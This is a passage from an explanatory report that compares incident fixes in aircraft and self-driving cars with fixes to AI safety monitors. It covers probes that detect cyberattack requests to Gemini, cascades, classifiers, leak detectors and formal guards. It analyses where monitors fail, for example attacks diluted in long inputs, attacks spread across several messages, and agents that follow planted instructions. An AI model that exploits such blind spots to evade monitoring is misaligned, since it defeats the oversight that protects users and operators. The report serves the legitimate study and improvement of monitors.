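The request includes monthly mileage in each driving mode, and the expected and actual reduction in crashes from each update. Mileage by mode is a better denominator than total mileage, but it still combines driving in clear weather and fog. To calculate a crash rate for poor visibility, the regulator would need the distance driven in those conditions. It could estimate that distance from weather records and the position of the sun, which don't depend on the monitor under investigation.

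A better visibility monitor also can't restore a view that the cameras have lost. It can only alert the driver, who needs several seconds to understand the problem. Radar can detect a vehicle through fog, but the Ford crashes showed that it has trouble distinguishing a stopped vehicle from the roadside. NHTSA asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla has publicly described a different remedy, a way of processing the raw camera signal that it says eliminates the effect of glare. If that works, it would recover information that the software had been losing, but cameras still couldn't see through thick fog.

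### Keeping the system out of the condition

The fastest fix is often to avoid the danger. Less than two months after the collision over the Potomac, the FAA closed the stretch of helicopter route beneath the approach to Reagan National Airport. By comparison, a change to TCAS II took more than 13 years from the Überlingen collision to the European deadline for adopting it.

Waymo used the same approach for motorways in 2026 after problems around construction zones. Waymo (2026) said in a recall report that it restricted motorway driving until it could identify and address the causes. It began installing new software on 16 June and began resuming motorway service on 25 June. According to Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), an Albanian news report, California barred the company from the state's motorways in November after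 its cars entered stretches closed for roadworks. If that report is right, Waymo's own restriction protected people while it lasted, but the company lifted it before the software was good enough.

Waymo chose not to stop operating around school buses. The Austin school district had asked it to stop from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had complied. The district told CBS News that Waymo refused the request.

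Such a pause would have immediately prevented most of the cars' encounters with school buses, whatever the cause of the violations. It would also have suspended Waymo's service for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours. The company says its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers are. If so, passengers switching to other cars would have somewhat increased the risk to pedestrians. A narrower restriction could have kept the cars off streets with bus stops only when buses were due, with much less disruption to service.

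Keeping the cars away from school buses makes the repair harder to evaluate, because there are no encounters in which to check whether they stop. During the restriction, Waymo could have tested the new software on closed roads with real buses, varying the direction of approach, the traffic and the answers from remote workers. It could then have returned to a few bus routes with a safety driver in each car and counted every encounter from the first day.

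## Targeted fixes in AI monitors

An AI monitor runs on the company's own servers, so a retrained classifier or a new rule covers all traffic as soon as engineers install it. Researchers can also run the old and new monitors on the same thousands of inputs and count the errors, which nobody could do with Waymo's cars and school buses. But the researchers usually have to write the dangerous inputs themselves, so good results may not carry over to real traffic.

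### A probe that missed attacks in long inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a targeted fix at Google DeepMind. The team built activation probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in messages to Gemini, Google's language model. Many harmless requests look similar, such as a student asking how a famous break-in worked or a programmer asking where a piece of code is weak.

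The probe works in four steps:

1. Gemini processes the request and computes a list of numbers for each token. The probe reads these lists at one layer in the middle of the model.
2. It converts each list into a score, which is high if that part of the text looks like an attack.
3. It combines the token scores into one score for the whole request.
4. If that score is above a threshold, the probe raises an alert.

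A second language model could read every request instead, but that might double the cost of the service. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model check.

The blind spot came from the third step. The simplest probe averages the token scores, and an average dilutes a short attack in a long text. Suppose an attack takes up 50 tokens that score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. In a text of $n$ tokens, the average is

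$$\frac{50 \times 5 - (n-50)}{n} = -1 + \frac{300}{n} .$$

The average is 2.0 in a 100-token text and −0.997 in a 100,000-token text. With a threshold of zero, the probe misses the attack in any text of 300 tokens or more. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because a harmless text of 100,000 tokens would average −1, only 0.003 lower, and real harmless texts almost certainly differ from each other by more than that.

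An attention probe learns to give suspicious tokens more weight in the average, but enough harmless tokens can still outweigh them. If each of the 50 attack tokens gets 100 times the weight of a harmless one, the weighted average in the 100,000-token text is still −0.71.

### From averages to maxima

The obvious alternative is to take the highest token score. The attack then scores 5 in a text of any length. But a longer text also has more chances to contain a harmless token with a high score. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold, and tokens are independent, the probability that a harmless 100,000-token text sets off the alarm is

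$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000} \approx 1-e^{-1} \approx 63\% .$$

A 100-token text has only a 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm. To keep false alarms on the long texts down to 1%, the rate per token would have to fall to about one in 10 million. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so high scores tend to cluster and fewer texts would contain one than these figures imply, but the false-alarm rate still rises with length.

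Kramár and colleagues tried several designs that use maxima. The one they chose for further tests averages the scores within each run of ten neighbouring tokens, again with learned weights, then takes the highest average. With equal weights, one stray token scoring 5 among nine at −1 gives an average of −0.4, which is below a threshold of zero. Ten tokens from the middle of the attack average 5. Under the assumptions above, only about one harmless 100,000-token text in 11,000 would contain two stray tokens close enough together to set off the alarm. Real texts cause more false alarms than this, because a harmless passage about computer security can contain many suspicious tokens in a row.

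### What the new design achieved

The researchers trained the probes on short requests and on conversations of several messages. They chose the thresholds on a separate validation set that contained only short requests. The final test included long inputs, which appeared in neither set.

Long inputs were left out of training to save money. The internal states for a million tokens take up so much memory that training on long inputs cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

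The long test inputs were short requests surrounded by enough public computer code to bring the text close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. Each attack appeared at the start, at the end, or just before the last block of code.

Each threshold minimised a weighted error in which the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests counted ten times as much as the miss rate. Attacks are so rare that even a small false-alarm rate affects far more people than misses do. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, these weights still treat a single miss as about 1,000 times as bad as a single false alarm.

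The table compares several probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that evaluated each request in full. The last column covers conversations that begin harmlessly and become dangerous over several messages.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Attacks over several messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
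| Highest ten-token average (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Sum of several token maxima | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% |
| Attention-weighted average, with long inputs in training | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

The selected probe missed 3.0% of long attacks, compared with 87.9% for the attention probe. Probes that used token maxima without the ten-token averages missed even fewer but raised many more false alarms. One version with 20 maxima caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long inputs.

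Adding long inputs to the training data also fixed the attention probe. The blind spot could therefore be repaired by either a better way of combining scores or more training examples, as with the typing errors that confused another probe. The better combination achieved nearly the same result with a small fraction of the training compute, but it raised the share of ordinary short requests flagged from 0.3% with the attention probe to 0.7% with the selected probe.

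The long-input results may be slightly optimistic because Kramár and colleagues selected the probe after comparing designs on the test data. Testing it on a new set of long inputs would be a stronger check. Every long attack in the test was also a compact request surrounded by harmless code. A maximum suits that arrangement, but it could miss a danger that builds up over many passages that each look harmless.

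Kramár and colleagues report that no design was best on every kind of input, and many results were too uncertain for them to recommend a single design. The selected probe still missed about a quarter of attacks spread over several messages, even though its training data contained such conversations. The study covered only what users write, not Gemini's answers. Deliberate evasion remains a problem for every monitor they tested. Google has nevertheless used the findings to put probes into the public version of Gemini.

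### Cascades

A false-alarm rate of 1.2% means about 12,000 alerts for every million harmless long inputs, far too many to block without a second check. One remedy is a cascade, in which a monitor that uses little compute handles clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a monitor that uses more. The probe clears requests that score below a lower threshold and flags those that score above an upper one, and a language model judges everything in between.

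The cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone when Flash judged about 8% of cases. Kramár and colleagues also report a cascade that had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Sending more cases to Flash eventually made the results worse, which suggests that the probe is right about some requests that Flash misjudges.

However, the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the ranking could be due to chance. The researchers also used the test data to trace how error changes with cost. They consider this harmless because they varied only one setting.

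A cascade can't repair every blind spot in the cheap monitor. Let $u$ be the share of dangerous cases that the probe clears by itself, $r$ the share that it refers, and $m_2$ the language model's miss rate on the referred cases. The cascade's miss rate is

$$m = u + r\,m_2 .$$

If the probe clears 3% of dangerous cases and refers 40% to the language model, which misses 15% of the cases it receives, the cascade misses 9% in total. But if an averaging probe clears 95% of long attacks because they score low, the cascade misses at least 95% of them, however good the language model is. An operator who knows of such a weakness can add a rule that refers every input of that kind to the language model, whatever its score.

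McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested a cascade for a broader task. Their probes were meant to detect conversations, such as those involving medical advice, in which a language model's answer could have serious consequences. They sent the conversations with probe scores closest to the median to a language model, then averaged the two monitors' scores. The combination did better than either monitor alone, even when the language model was less accurate than the probe.

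The rule for choosing cases to refer would need to change before use on real traffic. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median score fell between the two groups. If only one conversation in 1,000 is dangerous, the median conversation is clearly harmless, and the rule would refer many harmless cases while leaving the uncertain ones to the probe.

### Training with artificial or very few examples

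Another fix is to add training examples of the rare condition. Since real examples are scarce, McKenzie and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o write theirs. In its first attempts, certain words revealed the correct label, so they had it invent situations first and then write messages about them in different tones, lengths and languages. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label correctly.

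McKenzie and colleagues then tested the probes on six other collections, including medical notes and posts about mental health. The best probe's average AUC was over 0.95 on the data they used for development. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations in the final test, while the best language model caught 55%. They conclude that neither could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. A much higher false-alarm rate is acceptable when a probe is the first stage of a cascade.

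The probe improved significantly with as few as 32 examples from the setting where it would be used, half of them high-stakes. With more of these examples, it outperformed the best language model that had received only instructions. The artificial examples still helped when the researchers had 256 real ones.

These tests probably make the task look easier than it is. GPT-4o both wrote the training examples and labelled the test conversations, though the researchers checked some of the labels by hand and mostly agreed with them. They also discarded conversations that GPT-4o found ambiguous, which an operator can't do.

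For detecting high-stakes conversations, taking the maximum over tokens worked less well than averaging. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, and one alarming word may mean little. The fix for Gemini's long inputs therefore doesn't suit every probe. Engineers need to know whether the danger is likely to be in one passage or depend on the whole text.

An operator may have only a handful of real dangerous examples but thousands of harmless ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, compared two ways of training probes in that situation. One uses equal numbers of dangerous and harmless examples. The other keeps all the harmless examples, and most of the probes trained this way gave each dangerous example more weight to compensate. With 5 dangerous and 1,750 harmless examples, each dangerous one would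 count 350 times as much as each harmless one.

Keeping all the negative examples was tested on spam emails and on dishonest answers by a language model, two stand-ins for rarer dangers. With 1 to 10 positive examples, meaning spam or dishonest answers, it gave better results on average. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it raised the share of spam caught by 9.3 percentage points and the share of dishonest answers caught by 3.4. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain for spam shrank to 1.5 points.

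Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked a language model to write more spam based on the few real examples. Doubling the number of examples this way helped the probe about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Using this method to increase the number of examples 10 or 20 times made the probe worse, probably because it learned the language model's writing style. Some of the generated messages were nearly identical.

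The gains did not fully carry over to a new setting. When the researchers applied the email probes to spam text messages, keeping all the harmless examples slightly reduced the share of spam caught. Spam is also a simple concept for a modern language model, and the researchers tested the probes only on cases the model could judge correctly. A new kind of danger may be harder to recognise.

Testing a probe takes more than the handful of examples that may be enough to train it. If an operator sets aside ten dangerous cases for testing and the probe catches all of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, the 95% upper bound given by the exact equation behind the rule of three.

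### A classifier for nuclear weapons questions

Another targeted fix is a separate classifier for a single hazard. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, built one for conversations about developing nuclear weapons. It worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US energy department. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported in August that the company had begun using the classifier on a limited amount of Claude's traffic.

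The two organisations could not simply pool their data, because the agency had secrets to keep and Anthropic had users' privacy to protect. They worked around this as follows:

1. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude and drew up a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list contained only information that the agency could share.
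2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated hundreds of artificial test prompts, some worrying and some harmless.
3. The agency checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels.
4. Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly.

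The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it sounds. All the errors were misses, so the overall error rate of 3.8% equals the 5.2% miss rate times the share $d$ of prompts that were worrying. Solving $0.052\,d = 0.038$ gives $d \approx 73\%$. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. If there were about 300, only about 80 were harmless, and by the rule of three, the actual false-alarm rate on such prompts could be nearly 4%. Hardly any real conversations concern nuclear weapons development, so even a rate of 0.1% could produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

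In use, the classifier raised false alarms when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, flagging some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic then had a second automatic step summarise several flagged conversations together, and with that extra context it correctly identified them as harmless. A similar shift in what people discuss could cause false alarms again whenever the hazard is in the news.

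The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. This is useful evidence that the classifier and the surrounding software were working together. But the testers had made their prompts deliberately worrying, which may have made them easier to detect than a real user's questions. Anthropic said the classifier was effective on real traffic but didn't give a miss rate or a false-alarm rate. Estimating the miss rate would require reviewing conversations the classifier did not flag.

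### Narrow and broad checks

A detector for one named danger may miss a slightly different one. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, measured this problem for an assistant that serves several customers at once. The monitor must detect when one customer's private data leaks into the reply to another, but a single reply may not contain enough information to do so. For example, if the assistant states a delivery address, the text doesn't show whose it is.

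Xu therefore gave the monitors, which were language models, two replies to the same request, produced with different data for the other customers. If the address differs between the replies, another customer's data must have affected it. Xu tried a narrow check, which compares only the detail the customer asked for, and a broad check, which raises an alert at any difference. Some leaks appeared in the requested detail, and others in incidental remarks elsewhere.

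| Check | Leaks caught in the requested detail | Leaks caught in an incidental remark | Clean replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Broad | 100.0% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

Narrow checks caught almost none of the leaks that appeared outside the expected place. Broad checks caught most of them but flagged three-quarters of clean replies. One model, GPT-4o, did not apply the broad rule literally. It flagged only 6% of clean replies but caught just 40% of these leaks.

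The broad check fails because language models word their replies differently each time. Suppose a check compares several parts of a reply, and part $j$ changes harmlessly between runs with probability $q_j$. If the changes are independent, the false-alarm rate is

$$a = 1 - \prod_j (1-q_j) .$$

With one part that changes 10% of the time, the rate is 10%. With ten such parts, it is 65%.

Xu also derived when it pays to add another part to the check, if misses and false alarms count equally and the monitor sees as many leaks as clean replies. Let $P$ be the share of leaks that the check already covers and $p_j$ the share that would appear in the new part. Adding it improves the average accuracy only if

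$$p_j\,(1-q_j) > q_j\,P .$$

If the check covers 90% of leaks and adding the new part would cover another 5%, the new part must change harmlessly in fewer than about 5% of cases. The limit would be much stricter for real traffic with few leaks. Engineers can do more by reducing $q_j$. A monitor that compares the meaning of a remark instead of its wording ignores harmless rephrasing, so it can cover more of the reply with fewer false alarms.

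Narrow instructions can still be very effective against the danger they name. In another experiment, the monitors saw only one reply, and the leaked value was obviously of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. Seven language models averaged 58.9% balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of leaks caught and the share of clean replies passed), where guessing gives 50%. Adding one sentence asking whether the value was of the right kind raised the average to 83.8%. The same sentence made no difference when the reply contained no evidence of the leak.

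These experiments used short, artificial exchanges, so the exact percentages may not apply to real services. Xu's first version of the test also contained an unintended clue, because the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of the 28 pairs that could be ranked. Two leading language models had approved all the test material without flagging it, and removing the clue overturned three of Xu's findings. Artificial tests of rare dangers need a mechanical check for such clues, because a monitor can learn them instead of the danger.

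### From scores to alarms

A monitor that separates dangerous from harmless cases well on average can still be useless at the threshold an operator needs. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested whether probes could predict if an AI agent would carry out an instruction planted in a document it had read. One probe reached an AUC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 dangerous cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms.

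Both figures can be true if, for example, 6% of harmless cases score higher than every dangerous case and the other 94% score lower than every dangerous case. A random dangerous case then outscores a random harmless one 94% of the time, so the AUC is 0.94. But any threshold low enough to catch a dangerous case also flags at least 6% of the harmless ones, so an operator who can tolerate flagging only 5% of harmless cases would catch no dangerous ones.

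Gao's test was small and deliberately hard. Each case combined ten attempts at the same task, and there were 38 dangerous cases instead of the planned 40. Probes did better on two other datasets. Combined with monitors that read the text, they caught 64% of high-stakes messages and 72% of requests that a language model would refuse, at thresholds meant to allow 5% false alarms.

The thresholds did not always transfer to new data. Gao set some of them to allow at most 10% false alarms on one group of agent tasks. On new tasks, two monitors flagged 18.7% and 20.0% of harmless cases. An operator therefore needs to remeasure false alarms after any change in traffic or in the monitored system.

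An operator also has to decide what counts as one case. An agent may take many steps to complete a task, and the monitor may check each step. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{10} \approx 40.1\% .$$

Keeping the false-alarm rate for the whole task at 5% would require a rate of only about 0.5% for each check. With a stricter threshold at each step, the monitor would also miss more dangers.

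Setting a reliable threshold takes enough independent harmless cases. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among them and wants 95% confidence that at most 5% of new harmless cases will score higher. That takes 59 cases, by the equation behind the rule of three, and a 1% limit takes 299. Ten steps from the same task don't count as ten independent cases. In a test with a web-browsing agent, Gao had only 23 independent cases, too few to support even a 10% limit, so the procedure set no threshold. Each separate threshold for a rare condition, such as long inputs or a particular language, needs its own set of harmless cases.

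Checking steps as they happen can also make dangers harder to recognise. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 step-by-step solutions to hard physics questions, all written by language models. Physicists and AI models located the first false step in each solution that had one. Eight language models then looked for errors, either in the complete solution or one step at a time without seeing later steps.

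| | Complete solution | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 63.7% | 61.4% |
| Faulty solutions missed | 38.3% | 42.2% |
| First error located exactly | 26.1% | 19.6% |

Step-by-step checking did worse on all three measures. The difference in balanced accuracy is small enough to be chance, but the difference in locating the error is harder to attribute to chance. Yeadon and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven because the step-by-step monitors saw less information and made many more decisions.

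They also warn that false alarms accumulate over the steps, as in Gao's calculation. The monitor most prone to false alarms flagged about 82% of sound solutions when it checked each step. But it flagged 92% when it read each solution as a whole, so step-by-step checking did not cause its false alarms.

Monitors may do better with complete solutions partly because they can see the final answer. When Yeadon and colleagues also told them the correct answer, average balanced accuracy rose to 79.6%. Nearly all the improvement in finding errors came from solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The monitors showed no sign of improvement at catching faulty reasoning that reached the right answer. A monitor reviewing an agent's whole record could likewise overlook a dangerous step if the task ended well.

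The errors were ordinary mistakes in physics, not harmful actions, so the size of the effect may differ for safety monitors. Reviewing the whole record also comes too late to stop an agent from sending money or deleting files. An operator needs to have such actions checked beforehand, and can make the check more reliable by pausing the agent and giving the monitor the full record up to that point.

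## Which fixes carry over from physical systems to AI

Fixes from aircraft and cars can carry over to AI as devices, such as a terrain warning system that detects one hazard, or as methods, such as replaying a collision with a different alert threshold. Investigators can use replay on any monitor whose inputs they have kept. The arguments for and against transfer are mostly about devices.

### The case for independent guards

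Engineers who certify aircraft start from a numerical claim, such as no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains why testing alone can't support such a claim. If a system has run for $n$ hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running another $n$ hours without failing.

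One way to reach that figure is to treat every hourly failure probability $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally plausible at the start. The chance of $n$ clean hours is then the average of $(1-p)^n$ over all values of $p$, which is $1/(n+1)$. The chance that the next $n$ hours are clean too, given that the first $n$ were, is

$$\frac{1/(2n+1)}{1/(n+1)} = \frac{n+1}{2n+1} \approx \frac{1}{2} .$$

Testers would need to run a system for about a billion hours, or roughly 115,000 years, to support a claim that it fails only once in a billion hours. With a thousand copies running at once, the testing would still take more than a century.

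Aircraft makers need far less testing because they understand how their software works. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if makers are 95% confident from studying the design that it contains no faults, then $n$ hours of testing without a failure justify expecting about $10n$ more. Testing for 10,000 hours can support the first 100,000 hours of service, and a failure-free record in service can support the next period.

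Nobody can study a large neural network in this way, because its behaviour comes from training and its inner workings are mostly opaque. Bloomfield and Rushby propose trusting the network as little as possible and basing the safety claim on a guard placed beside it, ideally a simple monitor that engineers have written and verified by conventional means.

Their clearest example is a drone that AI software flies inside a fixed block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system computes the drone's position, and the guard overrides the AI software if the drone crosses the boundary. However badly the AI software flies, the drone can stray far only if the guard or the navigation system fails as well. The approach has four requirements:

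- a hazard that engineers can state precisely, with a tolerable failure rate
- a measurement of the surroundings that does not depend on the AI software
- a guard simple enough to verify
- an action that reliably makes the system safe, such as braking or turning back

A self-driving car has trouble measuring its surroundings because recognising pedestrians and road signs itself takes machine learning. A guard that checks the car's plans against a faulty picture of the road offers little protection. One solution is to change the task, for example by running a shuttle bus on its own fenced track, where it doesn't need to recognise pedestrians.

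Another answer is to add layers, as nuclear power stations do. The control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if both fail. Only the shutdown system has to meet the full safety target. Shutdowns are expensive, and the limitation system makes them rare. In a car, a second AI system could similarly intervene early so that a crude emergency brake is rarely needed.

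The nuclear shutdown system takes its own readings, whereas the second monitor in a cascade checks only the inputs that the first monitor passes to it. An AI developer could copy the shutdown system by sending every action of a dangerous kind, such as a large payment, to the final check.

### Monitors derived from formal requirements

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, propose a procedure for building such guards, which they call FAME:

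1. Safety engineers write each requirement as a formula in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured quantities may change over time.
2. A program turns the formula into a small monitor.
3. The monitor reads the AI software's inputs and outputs and checks them against the formula.
4. A violation triggers a response that engineers have prepared and verified, such as slowing down or switching to a simpler controller.
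5. Engineers use the recorded violations to retrain the AI software or correct the formula.

For example, the requirement "detect pedestrians reliably" is too vague to check. One formal version is

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{distance}<30 \,\wedge\, \text{pedestrian}) \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,\,0.1]}\,(\text{confidence}>0.8)\big) .$$

Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathbf{F}_{[0,\,0.1]}$ means "at some point within 0.1 seconds". Whenever the software has identified a pedestrian less than 30 metres away, its confidence must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds.

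Yang and Wang tested a similar rule in a driving simulator with the object detector YOLOv4. The rule required the detector's confidence in a pedestrian within 30 metres to stay above 0.8 in at least 90% of camera frames. In 100 runs with good visibility, the monitor raised no false alarms. In 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed the requirement 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. In one of the failures it caught, low sun hid a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor raised an alert because a person it had been tracking had disappeared. The monitor used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the detector.

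The 94% catch rate mostly measures how well the monitor applies its rule, rather than how many dangerous situations the rule covers. This is because Yang and Wang counted a run as a failure if the detector's output broke the same requirement that the monitor was built to check.

In both cases the monitor missed, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered that mistake. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that a real pedestrian must never receive the label "statue". A simulator has a record of which figures are pedestrians, so the rule is easy to check there. On a real road, the monitor would need another measurement to recognise the person, which a better formula can't supply.

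Yang and Wang acknowledge that the monitor depends on the quality of its rules and can't protect against a danger that no rule covers. Their 100 clean runs are also consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%, or about one needless intervention in every 28 runs. The experiment covered one simulated driving system and one family of rules, and they present their examples from medicine, finance and other fields as untested patterns.

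### The case against transfer

Guards need a list of hazards to check for, and there is no ready-made list for language. An aircraft can collide with another aircraft, the ground or an obstacle, but a general-purpose language model can do harm in as many ways as people can find uses for it. Bloomfield and Rushby concede much of this. They expect guards to work best where AI performs a specific function, and they conclude that general rules can't provide assurance for a general-purpose model.

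Language also lacks a quantity like distance. A guard that receives a request to rewrite an essay may be unable to distinguish a student who is cheating from someone improving their English, because both can use identical words and the guard can't observe their situations.

Learning from incidents also works less well when there are many rare hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from Koopman that compares two systems. Both fail seriously once per million requests, but the first has a few relatively common faults and the second has very many rare ones. The last two rows of the table show what happens if engineers perfectly repair every fault that appears in the first billion requests.

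| | Few faults | Many faults |
|---|---|---|
| Number of faults | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each one causes a failure | Once in 100 million requests | Once in 100 billion requests |
| Overall failure rate before repairs | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Share of faults that appear in a billion requests | Over 99.9% | About 1% |
| Failure rate after repairs | Almost zero | 99% of the old rate |

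In the system with many faults, engineers could investigate about a thousand incidents, correctly repair the fault behind each one, and reduce the failure rate by only 1%. Aviation's record of becoming safer one accident at a time would then be a poor guide to AI.

The calculation assumes that each repair removes exactly one fault, which is the main point in dispute. Changing how Gemini's probe combined token scores helped with long inputs on any subject, so it could remove thousands of these faults at once. A check for one leaked detail, however, caught almost nothing else. Whether incident-based repair works for AI therefore depends on how many misses share a cause. The Good–Turing estimate can give an early indication, because if the next miss is likely to come from a new condition, the system is probably the one with many faults.

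Unlike mountains, people also change their behavior in response to a fix. Someone whose harmless question gets blocked may rephrase it, leave out the context or split it into several messages, and the monitor then receives inputs unlike those in its tests. Bloomfield and Rushby note that predictions from past performance assume the future will resemble the past, which may not hold after software updates or changes in the environment. People adapt to physical systems too, and drivers paid less attention when automation handled more of the driving. But this affects how well drivers back up the monitor, whereas users who adapt to an AI monitor change the text it has to judge.

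### Six conditions for carrying over a repair

Neither side's argument applies to every fix. A special rule works only if engineers can name the hazard, and a lower threshold works only if false alarms cause little trouble. The table lists six such conditions.

| Condition | Aircraft | Cars | AI monitors | Repair that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can engineers name the hazard? | Yes | Mostly | In narrow services and for some topics | A special rule or a separate detector |
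| Is there an independent measurement? | Yes, such as height or distance | Yes for distance, less so for what an object is | Seldom for text, often for an agent's actions | A new sensor or a formal guard |
| Can investigators replay past incidents? | Yes, with assumptions about the pilots | Only if the car stored the data | Yes, if the operator kept the full input | A changed rule or inhibit rule |
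| Does anyone know the exposure? | Yes for flights, partly for close encounters | Yes for mileage, seldom for a rare condition | The operator can count requests but has to sample for dangers | A changed threshold, and any claim that a repair worked |
| Do the inputs stay similar after the repair? | Usually for years | Roads do, software and drivers less so | Often not | More training examples |
| Is a false alarm cheap? | Yes for a prompt to look, no for an order to climb | Yes for a chime, no for hard braking | Yes for a second automatic check, no for a police referral | A low threshold or a broad check |

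An AI company can make hazards easier to name by narrowing the service. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that an assistant that gives medical advice has no reason to discuss chemical weapons, so its operator can block the subject entirely. A general-purpose assistant has to distinguish dangerous chemistry questions from homework. Its operator can reasonably add a separate detector for a few severe hazards that experts can describe, such as the development of nuclear weapons, but this doesn't cover the remaining hazards.

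The lack of an independent measurement is the biggest obstacle to copying devices. Ferreira and colleagues describe a factory robot that must not hit anyone. Its monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, which a laser measures. At speed $v$ and deceleration $a$, the braking distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} ,$$

so a robot moving at 2 metres per second and slowing by 2 metres per second every second needs 1 metre to stop. The monitor brakes if anything comes closer than that plus a margin for reaction time. It doesn't have to recognise a person, because stopping for a box does little harm. No comparable number separates a safe paragraph from a dangerous one. Another language model can give a second opinion, but it reads the same words and may share the first model's errors.

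AI agents are a partial exception because they act through software that keeps exact records. A conventional program can check the amount of a payment, the number of files an agent is about to delete and the address it is writing to. Yang and Wang suggest limiting the total value of orders that an automated trader places in any five minutes. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly point out that engineers can test plans, designs and computer code with ordinary analysis tools, however the AI produced them.

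Fixed limits on an agent's actions are the closest AI equivalents of a geofence, and they have the same weaknesses. A cap on payments stops an agent from emptying an account but not from paying the wrong person a small sum. The cap is easy to verify and gives the same result however the user words the request, so it avoids two of the main objections to language guards.

Replaying a past incident with a changed monitor is easier for AI than for physical systems if the operator has kept the full input. It becomes harder once the changed monitor would have acted, because nobody knows what the user would have written next. Aviation investigators face the same problem when they assume that a pilot would have obeyed a new order.

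An incident involving an AI agent is harder to reconstruct than one involving only a conversation, because the agent also reacts to web pages, files and other programs, which may have changed since. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) identifies three kinds of information that investigators are likely to need: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used. An operator that stores only the conversation can rerun the text monitor on it but may not be able to explain the agent's actions.

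Exposure is easier to measure for an AI operator than for a carmaker. Every request passes through the operator's servers, so the operator can count all the long documents or messages in Hausa. Waymo's critics had only weeks and total mileage to judge its school-bus remedy by. The AI operator still has to estimate how many of the requests were dangerous, and outsiders usually can't count the requests of a given type or the dangerous ones among them.

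Repairs can work even when inputs keep changing, but the changes limit how long test results remain valid. The map in a terrain warning system needs an update when someone builds a runway. A classifier's threshold may need checking after a new language model, a product change or a week of unusual news. Repairs that remove a structural weakness, such as averaging that dilutes short passages, should remain effective longer than repairs that add examples of past writing.

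The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens after the alert. AI operators have an advantage because they can respond to a doubtful case with another automatic check that the user never notices. They lose this advantage when they respond by blocking an answer, closing an account or calling the police. A broad check that flags most harmless replies is therefore useless for blocking answers, but it could work as a first stage if the next stage were accurate enough and took little enough compute.

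### Methods carry over more easily than devices

Methods for finding and analysing failures need fewer of these conditions. Engineers developed one such method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), for complex machinery. Analysts list every command that one part of a system can give another, then ask how each command could cause harm if it came too late, came when it shouldn't, or never came.

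If an AI company fails to refer a dangerous user to the police, an attack may go ahead. If it refers a harmless user, officers may frighten someone for no reason. If it refers a user only after weeks of review, the referral may be useless. For each case, analysts look for causes in the classifier, the reviewers' instructions and the flow of information between the classifier and the reviewers. This method doesn't require an equivalent of physical distance, and it covers failures that occur after a correct alert.

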